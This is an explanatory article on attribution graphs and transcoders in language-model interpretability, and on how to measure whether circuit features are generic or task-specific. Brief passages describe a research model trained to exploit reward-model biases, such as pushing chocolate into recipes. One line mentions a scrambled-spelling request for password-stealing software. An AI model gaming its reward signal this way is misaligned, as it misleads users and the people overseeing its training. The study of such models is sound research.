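# Generic and bespoke features in attribution graphs of language models

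## How an attribution graph is built and read

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps by which a language model reaches one output on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, units that researchers extract from the model and that often correspond to concepts people can name, such as Texas or the name of a sport. Its arrows show how strongly one feature raises or lowers another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known graphs in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, mostly on a small 18-layer research model called 18L. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

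### Inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and produces one new token at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and then the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, so every position carries a running total, called the residual stream. Later layers read what earlier layers have added to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, with higher logits making tokens more probable.

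Most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated concepts. Researchers suspect that this happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. Tracing an output back through the neurons might therefore produce an accurate path that a reader can't interpret.

### Training a transcoder

To get around this, researchers train a second network to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using more readable units. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had done this for single layers. Their transcoder takes the same input as an MLP and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more units, few of which are active at any moment. In a blind check of 50 such units from one layer of a small model, they found an interpretable pattern in 41,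 a possible one in 8 and none in 1.

Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The activations of the features at that layer are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

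Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ belongs to one feature and acts as a pattern to look for. The better the stream matches the pattern, the higher the number, and the JumpReLU function sets every number below a threshold to zero. The CLT then approximates the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Each active feature in layer $\ell$ or an earlier layer adds its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, scaled by how active it is.

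Training minimizes two quantities together. The first is the squared difference between the CLT's output and the real MLP output, summed over layers. The second is a sparsity penalty, to which each active feature contributes. A feature's contribution grows with its activation and the size of its decoder vectors but levels off, so a very active feature adds little more than a fairly active one, and the total penalty is close to a count of the active features. The researchers choose a coefficient that sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features, so the resulting dictionary (the full set of features a transcoder has learned) depends on that choice as well as on the model.

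The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, with about 235 active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so the features don't capture a good deal of what the MLPs compute. The largest CLT for 18L has a lower error, about 11.5%, with fewer features: 10 million in total and 88 active per token.

### An exact copy, for one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with the CLT in place of its MLPs. At each layer, it computes the features from the residual stream and replaces the MLP's output with the sum of what the features write there. Attention works as before. With the largest CLT for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To exclude trivial cases, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that 18L gets right with less than 80% confidence. The 50%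 figure does not apply to Haiku, whose CLT has a larger reconstruction error.

A replacement model that agrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular output, because small errors in early layers compound in later ones. So the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which set how much each position draws from each earlier one, and the denominators it uses to normalise its vectors. The local model uses these recorded values as constants. At every position and layer, it also adds an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's version of it.

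With these corrections, the local replacement model matches the original exactly on every activation and every logit. Even a very poor CLT would match this way, because the corrections add back everything it missed, so the match doesn't show that the CLT is good. A poor CLT does make the graph harder to interpret. Each error term becomes an error node, which feeds into other nodes but has no inputs of its own and no interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues show a bad case, in which Haiku refuses a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show where the refusal came from. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it.

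### What an edge measures

The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. With attention and normalisation fixed, the effect of one feature on the input of another is linear, and a single product describes it:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature $s$. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ measures how well the output of $s$ matches the input that activates the target feature $t$, summed over all paths from $s$ to $t$ that pass through no other feature.

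An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers per position, and a "Texas" feature on the last token has an activation of 4 and the decoder vector (0.5, 0, 1). In a later layer, a "say Austin" feature has the encoder vector (0.6, 0.9, 0.2). The weight is the dot product of the two vectors, 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.2, an unrelated feature adds −0.5 and the error nodes add 0.3, the edges into "say Austin" sum to 3. With a threshold of 1.5, the feature's activation is 3. Without the "Texas" feature, the sum would be 1, which is below the threshold, so "say Austin" would not activate.

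Dunefsky and colleagues stress that the activation of 4 is specific to this prompt, whereas the weight of 0.5 comes only from the trained vectors and would be the same for any other prompt. (Where the route passes through attention, the weight also depends on the prompt's attention pattern.) The fixed weights by themselves are a poor guide to which connections serve many tasks, because Ameisen and colleagues found large weights between features that never fire together, so those connections have no effect.

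### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the researchers compute each node's influence, a score for how much it affects the output through all paths in the graph. They first express each edge as a share of the total input to its target, ignoring signs so that an edge that suppresses its target counts as much as one that excites it. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes and edges, usually about a tenth of the nodes, which often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

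Researchers then use their judgement to label each feature, based on the passages of text on which it fires and the tokens it promotes. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words. Those in late layers are often output features, which make a certain token more likely, so a label such as "say Austin" describes them best. The features in between are more abstract and harder to name. Researchers also use judgement to group features that do a similar job on the prompt into supernodes, which become the boxes in the diagram.

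An acronym prompt shows how to read an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave 18L the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued with "DAG". Three features activate on "Digital", each for the word in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so the researchers group them into one supernode. Paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for outputting each word's first letter in the right position, then to "say DA_" and "say DAG", and finally to the output. Other features activate when the text is partway through an acronym, and these promote the answer directly. "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns, an effect the graph doesn't show because it treats those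 patterns as fixed.

Grouping features into supernodes still depends on human judgment. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no version that produced all the groupings they needed. Researchers have since applied attribution graphs to other kinds of model, and in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph. A supernode is therefore partly an interpretation, and two careful people could group the same features differently.

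### Testing a graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, and the original model may work differently. To test this, researchers change some features inside the original model and see whether the other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues finalized their labels and groupings before they measured the results of these interventions.

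The researchers choose a supernode and a range of layers. They replace the features' normal contribution to the MLP outputs in that range with an altered one, hold those outputs at the altered values, and run the model from the end of the range. They keep the attention patterns frozen throughout. For the acronym, they set each supernode to the negative of its normal activation. Reversing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as the graph implied. Reversing "say _A", a supernode with a single feature, barely changed the output until they made the intervention five times as strong. To change an output, the researchers often have to push features well below zero, even though setting them to zero should be enough. They attribute this to the features capturing only part of each mechanism.

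These tests are weaker than they may look. When one feature feeds directly into another, suppressing the first will lower the second almost by construction, because the experiment changes the quantity from which the researchers computed the edge. Effects further downstream and on the model's output are better tests of the graph. The researchers also try several layer ranges and typically report the one with the largest effect, which biases the tests toward confirming the graph.

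Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. But when Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later and then diverged over the following layers, so the graphs are better evidence for short steps than for long chains.

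### Which graphs get published

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they warn that this is hard to quantify. The published cases are successes, which they call a biased sample. They add that even in those cases, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of the results also hold in other models. Anthropic released code for making graphs on openly available models in May 2025. In a joint report with researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and Decode, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues traced the step from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. They also explain that a graph is an "execution trace" of a single run, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

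The published diagrams are also selective because Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave out parts they call boring but necessary, such as the features that register a prompt as a maths problem. Lindsey and colleagues report that such parts make up much of a typical graph. They are probably the most likely to recur across tasks, so a diagram may well make a model look more specialised than it is. One graph also gives little indication of which remaining parts would appear in graphs for other tasks. The features for being inside an acronym presumably fire for other organisations' names too. The "say DAG" feature might fire only for this invented group, or it might fire wherever a computer scientist writes about directed acyclic graphs.

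## What makes a feature generic, and how its share could be counted

A feature's selectivity is how narrow the condition is under which it fires, and its reuse is how many different tasks or contexts it causally contributes to. A feature such as "say DAG" could be narrow because it has high selectivity or because it has low reuse. A feature is generic if its reuse is high and bespoke if its reuse is low, whatever its selectivity.

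### Selective features with many uses

A feature for Texas rarely fires, because most text has nothing to do with Texas. But a model could use the same feature to name the state's capital, list its largest cities, continue a story set in Houston or answer a question about its tax law. The feature would therefore count as narrow if judged by when it fires but generic if judged by what it contributes to, at least among tasks that concern Texas.

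Features are often more specific than their labels. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of Texas, and one of the Texas features they found fires on text about law and government in the state. The legal part of its meaning hardly matters for producing "Austin", but it could matter a great deal on another prompt.

Arithmetic provides a better example. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one of the active features is a lookup feature, which works like one cell of an addition table. It responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found that it also fires in text with no plus sign, although its narrow condition can make it look bespoke, since only 2% of all pairs of final digits are a 6 and a 9 in either order. In a table of astronomical measurements, it fires just before the end time,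 minute 45, of a period that began at minute 6 and should last 38 or 39 minutes. It also fires in a column of costs that rise by a fixed amount, and in academic references.

One of these references is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict its year of publication, 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, and adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. So the feature is both very selective and widely reused.

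Conversely, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model whose features for certain biases fired in every dialogue between a user and the assistant, although each bias affected the model's answers only where it was relevant. The model had been specially trained to give answers that suit the biases of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate.

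### Three tests of reuse

The simplest way to look for reuse is a firing test, which runs the model on a lot of text and records where the feature fires. This takes little compute, but a feature can fire without affecting the output, or fire in many contexts because it is polysemantic. For example, when studying a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays, Ameisen and colleagues included in their group of "Michael Jordan" features one that fires more strongly on the word "synergy". The feature has no obvious function that is the same in both contexts.

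The choice of text also matters. Ameisen and colleagues had trouble telling whether some addition features respond to only a few numbers or whether those numbers were just common in their sample. Looking only at the sample, they also mistook a feature for adding 6 and 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5, because of what came next in the text. A feature for any sum ending in 5 could be reused much more widely, since many pairs of numbers have such a sum.

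A graph test is stricter because it requires the feature to survive pruning in the attribution graphs of many prompts, so the feature must have some influence on the output each time. The result depends on the pruning cut-off. A feature that falls just above the cut-off on one prompt and just below it on another will look bespoke even if it does nearly the same thing on both.

In a causal test, researchers suppress or replace a feature inside the original model on many tasks and check whether the change has the same effect on each. This test takes the most work, and its result depends on what the researchers count as the same effect.

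The difficulty is that a feature can make the same contribution to a calculation in two prompts but affect the final answer differently. For example, Haiku completes the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, as they would on a plain sum, but they also feed features that use the 9 as an intermediate step.

The tests can give very different generic shares. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and picked out 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual. Of these, 20 fired on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The generic share is therefore 74% by the firing test and 37% by the graph test.

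The causal test covered only whole groups of features. Replacing the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt made the model produce a synonym in the right language every time. The group clearly has the same function in all three languages, but the experiment doesn't show which of its features contribute to the effect in each language.

Features with low influence in a graph can still change the model's answer. When the model trained to indulge biases recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup, the path from the bias features to that answer was weak, but suppressing those features changed the answer to "vegetables".

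What counts as generic also depends on whether one tests a feature or a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that fired on all of them, but each feature they saw fired on only some. A supernode called "say 'during'" would pass the firing test although each of its members fails. Because one concept can be split over several features in this way, Lindsey and colleagues regard the amount of generalisation they can detect as a lower bound.

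### Why influence scores don't sum to a fixed total

If everyone agreed on which features are generic, the simplest way to measure their share would be to count nodes, but this gives a feature that barely affects the answer the same weight as one that dominates it. Weighting each node by its influence seems better, although influence also has a drawback.

To compute it, Ameisen and colleagues put the edges, already expressed as shares of each target's input, into a matrix $A$ with a row for each target node and a column for each source node. Every row sums to 1, except the rows for tokens and error nodes, which have no inputs. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ gives those of three-step paths, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is

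$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because edges only run forwards through the model. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row of $B$. If the graph has several candidate outputs, the score is an average over their rows, weighted by the probability of each output.

Take a chain of three nodes, in which the token "Dallas" is the only input to a "Texas" feature and the "Texas" feature is the only input to the output "Austin". With the nodes in that order,

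$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the bottom row of $B$, "Dallas" and "Texas" each have an influence of 1. The total is 2, although both nodes lie on the same path to a single output. With a "say Austin" feature between "Texas" and the output, the total would be 3. In general, the total is the average number of steps in the paths to the output, weighted by path strength. A long chain therefore adds more to the total than a short one that carries the same signal.

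Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), whose features write only to their own layer, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. One path in the PLT graph went through seven steps of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features in the first layer. Adding up influence in the PLT graph would count Copenhagen again at each of those steps.

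One can still compute a share of influence by dividing by the total. The pruning algorithm does this when it ranks the nodes and, by default, keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of all influence. This gives a share of the steps on the way to the output, which is not quite the same as a share of the output. One could instead measure how much of the influence passes through at least one generic feature, but the generic and bespoke shares would then overlap, because a path from "capital" to "say Austin" would count in full towards both.

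### What to divide by

The total also depends on which nodes are in it. The widest choice is every active feature. With about 235 active per token in Haiku's largest CLT, a prompt of ten tokens would have some 2,350 of them, most with little effect on the answer. Using the pruned graph removes most of these, but its size depends on the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a single prompt, in which the model has to finish the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group":

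| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features still in the graph, weighted by each node's influence. Twenty generic nodes that survived every threshold would make up 8% of the largest graph and 74% of the smallest. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary, a compromise between keeping the important paths and keeping the graph readable.

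Lindsey and colleagues pruned the published Haiku graphs a second time to make them easier to explore, after tagging nodes of interest so that the algorithm would keep them. They also merged the error nodes at each token position into one. Node counts from these graphs are therefore not comparable with those in the table, and the features left to count depend partly on what interested the researchers.

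The drawn diagram is the narrowest choice and probably the worst for counting the share of generic features, because it omits the "boring" features, which are likely to be among the most generic. Lindsey and colleagues mention boring features that detect a maths problem, and many others that make the model more likely to output a number but don't determine which number.

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams are sufficient to explain because of these omissions. They suggest a more principled way to find the interesting parts, which is to take a family of similar prompts and exclude the features present on all of them. That might produce clearer diagrams, but a count of their generic features would leave out the ones most widely shared within the family.

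For the Dallas prompt, the largest of the three choices has more than fifty times as many features as the smallest. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, traced the prompt in Gemma-2-2B and obtained 1,182 features after light pruning. Their program, which groups features by how they respond to a handful of related prompts, placed 458 of these in eight supernodes. A hand-made version of the graph on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, has 21 features in five supernodes.

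### A worked count

An invented example shows how far the choices can move the answer. Suppose a graph for the Dallas prompt has 30 feature nodes in six groups, with their influence already scaled to add up to 100:

| Group | Nodes | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| "say a capital" | 4 | 20 |
| "capital" | 3 | 15 |
| "statement of fact" | 9 | 10 |
| "Texas" | 6 | 25 |
| "Dallas" | 3 | 10 |
| "say Austin" | 5 | 20 |

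A natural first attempt is to call the top three groups generic, since none of them has anything to do with a particular place. They contain 16 of the 30 nodes and 45 of the 100 units of influence. But "Texas" serves many tasks too, and "statement of fact" is the sort of group that a diagram might omit as boring. The shares under each decision are:

| Decision | Share by nodes | Share by influence |
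|---|---|---|
| Top three groups are generic | 53% | 45% |
| "Texas" is generic as well | 73% | 70% |
| Top three are generic, but the diagram omits "statement of fact" | 33% | 39% |

The last row divides by what remains in the diagram, so the share by influence is 35 out of 90. Across the table, the share ranges from a third to nearly three quarters, even though the model and prompt stay the same.

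Some of these decisions depend on the purpose of the count. A count of how much machinery different tasks share should include "statement of fact", because the model uses it here and presumably elsewhere. A count meant to explain why the model said "Austin" and not "Sacramento" can reasonably leave that group out. How to treat "Texas" is more of an empirical question, and answering it would take prompts that ask other things about Texas.

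The example also leaves out error nodes, which nobody can classify as generic or bespoke. For a prompt that 18L completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt, even with their largest CLT. A share computed from features alone would omit the other 39%.

### The nearest published figure

There seems to be no published figure for the generic share of a traced graph. Birardi and Paulo come closest, comparing two graphs from Gemma-2-2B, one for the capital of the state containing Dallas and one for the capital of the state containing Oakland. Their program assigned 119 features that appear in both graphs to the same supernode in each. These "scaffold" features carry 50.6% of the influence in the Dallas graph and 49.2% in the Oakland graph.

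Another 29 features appear in both graphs but under different names. Fifteen are under "say Austin" in the Dallas graph and "say Sacramento" in the Oakland graph, so they may be features for saying a capital. Counting all 29 as shared would raise the figure to 62.9% in both graphs. The features that appear in only one graph, 55 for Dallas and 62 for Oakland, account for about a fifth of the influence.

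This does not show that about half of a typical graph is generic. Birardi and Paulo note that Dallas and Oakland have a higher overlap than about 93% of the pairs of states they examined, and that the averages are 10 to 15 percentage points lower. The scaffold's influence is also concentrated in the early layers, where features mostly respond to particular words. Because the two prompts are identical except for the name of the city, any feature that responds to "capital" or "of" will appear in both graphs.

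The comparison also changes the place but keeps the question the same, which makes features for capitals look more generic than features for Texas. Comparing the Dallas prompt with one about the governor of Texas would instead tend to make "Texas" look generic and "say a capital" look bespoke. A fair estimate of reuse would need prompts that vary both the place and the question.

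## Single-prompt tracing: factual recall in two steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", giving it a probability of 98%. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku gets this answer partly in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as a person probably would. It also uses a direct link from Dallas to Austin, memorised from similar sentences in its training text. The step from Texas to Austin could be reused for a question about any city in Texas, whereas the direct link could help only with questions about Dallas.

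### The six groups

The diagram has six groups of features. "Dallas" features, and to a lesser extent "state" features, activate a "Texas" group. Separately, "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" then together raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and by activating "say Austin" features.

The evidence for generic features is strongest for "capital". Four of its features fire most strongly on the exact word "capital", but others respond to the idea. Lindsey and colleagues describe one that fires on the word "capitals", at later points in questions about state capitals, and on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. Another fires on phrases for "capital" in several languages, including Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. This evidence comes only from a firing test, but a feature specific to one narrow task would be unlikely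 to respond in so many languages.

"Say a capital" is generic as a group, but its features differ in what they promote and when they fire. One promotes the capitals of various US states. Another mainly promotes the capitals of countries, yet fires most strongly on lists of US states and their capitals. A third often fires just before the name of a country's capital, such as Warsaw or Canberra, but the tokens it promotes most strongly seem unrelated to capitals. A different question about capitals might therefore activate only some of these features.

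The evidence on "state" and "Dallas" is weaker. The graph for the same question about Oakland also has a "state" group, which suggests that the group doesn't depend on the city, though groups with the same label may contain different features. The "Dallas" features are specific to one city but may well contribute to many kinds of question about it, which this experiment doesn't test.

The "Texas" group is harder to classify. Its features respond to different contexts involving the state, and none is specific to Dallas or Austin. One represents Texan law and government, though the legal part hardly matters for this answer. Lindsey and colleagues call such features multifaceted. They consider the features' narrowness a limitation of the dictionary, which often splits a concept more finely than they would like.

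This makes reuse harder to judge. The question about the capital might activate the law feature because a capital is a seat of government, while a question about Texan music might activate other members of the group instead. "Texas" could then look like a single unit that many tasks share, even though each task uses a different part of it.

The "Say Austin" group looks the most bespoke. One of its features fires on landmarks in central Texas, and the researchers placed it there because "Austin" is the token it promotes most strongly. The group could presumably contribute whenever a text is about to name the city, such as in a travel guide, but it would always promote the same word.

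Lindsey and colleagues also noticed a feature in the late layers that lowers the probability of "Austin" where it is the likely next token. They suspect it helps regulate the model's confidence, and they found a similar feature for the word "rabbit" in their graph of a rhyming poem. Each of these features is bespoke because it acts on a single word, but many words seem to have a feature like this.

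### Suppressing one group at a time

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed five of the groups in turn, setting each to −2 times its normal activation, and recorded what the model would write next:

| Group suppressed | Likely continuations |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" (98%) |
| "Dallas" | "Albany" (34%), "Sacramento" (33%) |
| "Texas" | "located" (8%), "not" (7%), "Austin" (6%) |
| "state" | "Austin" (91%) |
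| "capital" | "Texas" (66%), "the" (6%) |
| "say a capital" | "Texas" (76%), "located" (4%), "Houston" (3%) |

Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups to zero but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. The features for capitals can therefore work without the features for Dallas and Texas, which is better evidence that they are generic than the list of texts on which they fire. With "say a capital" suppressed instead, the model kept to the right state but no longer named a capital, and its most likely answer was "Texas".

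The result for "Texas" fits this account less well. Without "Dallas", the model named another state's capital. With "Texas" reversed, the probability instead spread over words such as "located" and "not", even though "say a capital" stayed at full strength. An active "say a capital" group therefore isn't always enough to make the model name a capital. Perhaps the "Dallas" features, which were still active, conflicted with the reversed "Texas" features.

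"State" made little difference here, probably because "Dallas" alone is enough for the model to retrieve Texas. The word would matter much more if the model had to distinguish this prompt from "the capital of the country containing Dallas". A weak effect on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a group has few uses.

### Replacing Texas with another place

If the answer depends on an intermediate "Texas" step, then changing that step should change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues took the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, activated them on the Dallas prompt and suppressed the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento". They did the same with features from four other prompts, each about a different city:

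| City in the source prompt | Features injected | Strength | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

All five swaps worked, even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas and still asked about a state. The step that receives "Texas" must therefore be fairly general, since it can also take a province, a country and an empire that no longer exists. (Other researchers have since run entity swaps on a much larger scale in Gemma-2-2B.)

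The three places that aren't US states needed a stronger injection. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanisms active on this prompt. If so, the receiving step is general but works best with US states. A plausible reason, based on the graph, is that the "state" features are still active and at least one of the "say a capital" features favours the capitals of US states.

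However, the strengths may not be comparable. Each is a multiple of the features' own activation, and the "China" group might contain fewer features than the "California" group or capture less of what the model represents about the place. The dictionary is also less likely to include good features for obscure subjects, which could explain the result for the Byzantine Empire but is unlikely to explain the one for China. The strengths also don't follow a smooth trend as places become less like a US state. The published strength is 8× for both British Columbia and the Byzantine Empire, although British Columbia is much more like a US state.

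Running the swaps in the other direction would help distinguish these explanations. If "Texas" features also needed a strength of 8× on the Shanghai prompt, the receiving step would probably be tuned to the kind of place in the question. If 2× were enough, the "China" features would more likely be weak.

Even if swaps worked in every case, they would not show where the model stores the individual facts. It might have a separate mechanism for each pair, one that turns Texas and "capital" into Austin and another that turns California and "capital" into Sacramento. Or the representation of Texas might already contain Austin, along with the state's governor and its largest city, so a single mechanism only has to pick out the capital.

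*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the second arrangement. Suppose a model has to store $R$ facts about each of $N$ subjects. Each subject's vector can be a sum of $R$ vectors, one for each fact, and the MLP uses the relation in the question to select which one to read out. A single-layer transformer with a small MLP can then store all $NR$ facts in vectors whose length grows only in proportion to $R \log N$. Experiments on trained models confirmed that the MLP acted as a generic selector and that the subjects' vectors held the individual facts.

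Haiku might use a generic selector, but the five swaps can't show whether it does, because a collection of separate mechanisms would give the same five answers. The generic share depends on which it uses. If Haiku uses a generic selector, the step from Texas to Austin is a shared mechanism acting on a bespoke representation, whereas if it uses separate mechanisms, the step itself is bespoke.

### The shortcut

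The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypasses "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues often find that one group influences another by several routes of different lengths. Biologists use the term "coherent feedforward loop" for a direct and an indirect route whose effects have the same sign.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) provides a convenient notation for the two routes. Let $e_0$ be Dallas, $r_0$ the relation "state containing" and $r_1$ the relation "capital of". The answer is

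$$e_2 = r_1(r_0(e_0))$$

and the intermediate result $e_1 = r_0(e_0)$, here Texas, is called the bridge entity. A model can apply $r_0$ and then $r_1$, or it can store the combined relation $r_1 \circ r_0$ and go straight from Dallas to Austin.

Suppressing the "Texas" features gives some idea of how much the shortcut contributes. The "Dallas" features stayed at full strength, so the shortcut should still have been working, and "say Austin" kept 21% of its normal activation. But the probability of "Austin" fell from 98% to 6%, so the shortcut wasn't enough to preserve the answer. This test probably underestimates the shortcut's contribution, because reversing the "Texas" features pushes the model away from Austin instead of just removing their support. Setting them to zero would be a fairer test.

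A rough count shows that the shortcut is much more bespoke than the two-step route. Suppose a model knows 500 cities, ten in each of 50 states, and has to answer 20 questions about each city's state. Direct links would require 500 × 20 = 10,000 associations. With an intermediate step, the model needs 500 links from cities to states and 50 × 20 = 1,000 from states to answers, or 1,500 in total. But if the only question were the state's capital, direct links would require slightly fewer associations, 500 instead of 550. An intermediate step therefore saves more associations when the model can reuse it for many questions.

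*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* describes a similar theoretical trade-off. To answer a $k$-step question without writing out the steps, a transformer needs either an MLP whose width grows with the number of facts, $NR$, or vectors whose length grows roughly as $R^k$, where $R$ is the number of relations. The second option resembles storing every combination of relations in advance, which for ten relations and two steps means 100 combinations.

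### Michael Jordan's sport

Ameisen and colleagues found two paths with similarly different roles in 18L, the small research model. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model assigns "basketball" a probability of 65%. One path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to "say a sport" features, which promote basketball, football and other sports. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features for discussions of basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football".

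Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group strongly affected the answer but affected the other group much less, so the two paths run largely in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues describe the same two paths in Haiku. "Say a sport" is like "say a capital", because both narrow the answer to a type of word without choosing a specific word. The basketball features are more like "Texas" than "say Austin", because they concern a subject that could come up in many other tasks.

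A large effect on the answer doesn't reveal which path is generic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is choosing between "basketball", "football", "Chicago" and "the", all starting with a score of 0. The general path adds 3 to both sports. The Jordan path adds 2 to "basketball", 2 to "Chicago" (where he played for years) and −1 to "football". The scores are then 5, 2, 2 and 0. To get probabilities, the model raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives "basketball" 90%.

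Without the general path, the probability of "basketball" drops to 46%, level with "Chicago". Without the Jordan path, it drops to 48%, level with "football". The two paths are about equally important by this measure, so only the wrong answers show how they differ. Similarly, the best evidence about the groups in the Dallas graph comes from the model's outputs in place of "Austin".

### Two-step recall in other studies

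Before anyone traced the Dallas prompt, researchers were already studying whether models connect two facts internally. According to the review of the field in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used interventions in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) to look for each step and to check whether both occur together. Lindsey and colleagues read the earlier work as evidence that models do genuine two-step reasoning, to a degree that varies with context.

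*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews the "compositionality gap", a term from Press and colleagues (2023) for cases in which a model knows two facts but can't answer the question that combines them. It also reports that Biran and colleagues (2024) and Yu and colleagues (2025) found that models often retrieve the right bridge entity but don't use it in their higher layers. In the Dallas example, such a model would activate "Texas" but not reach "Austin". Finding a bridge entity in a graph therefore doesn't show that the second step works, which is why the swaps are important.

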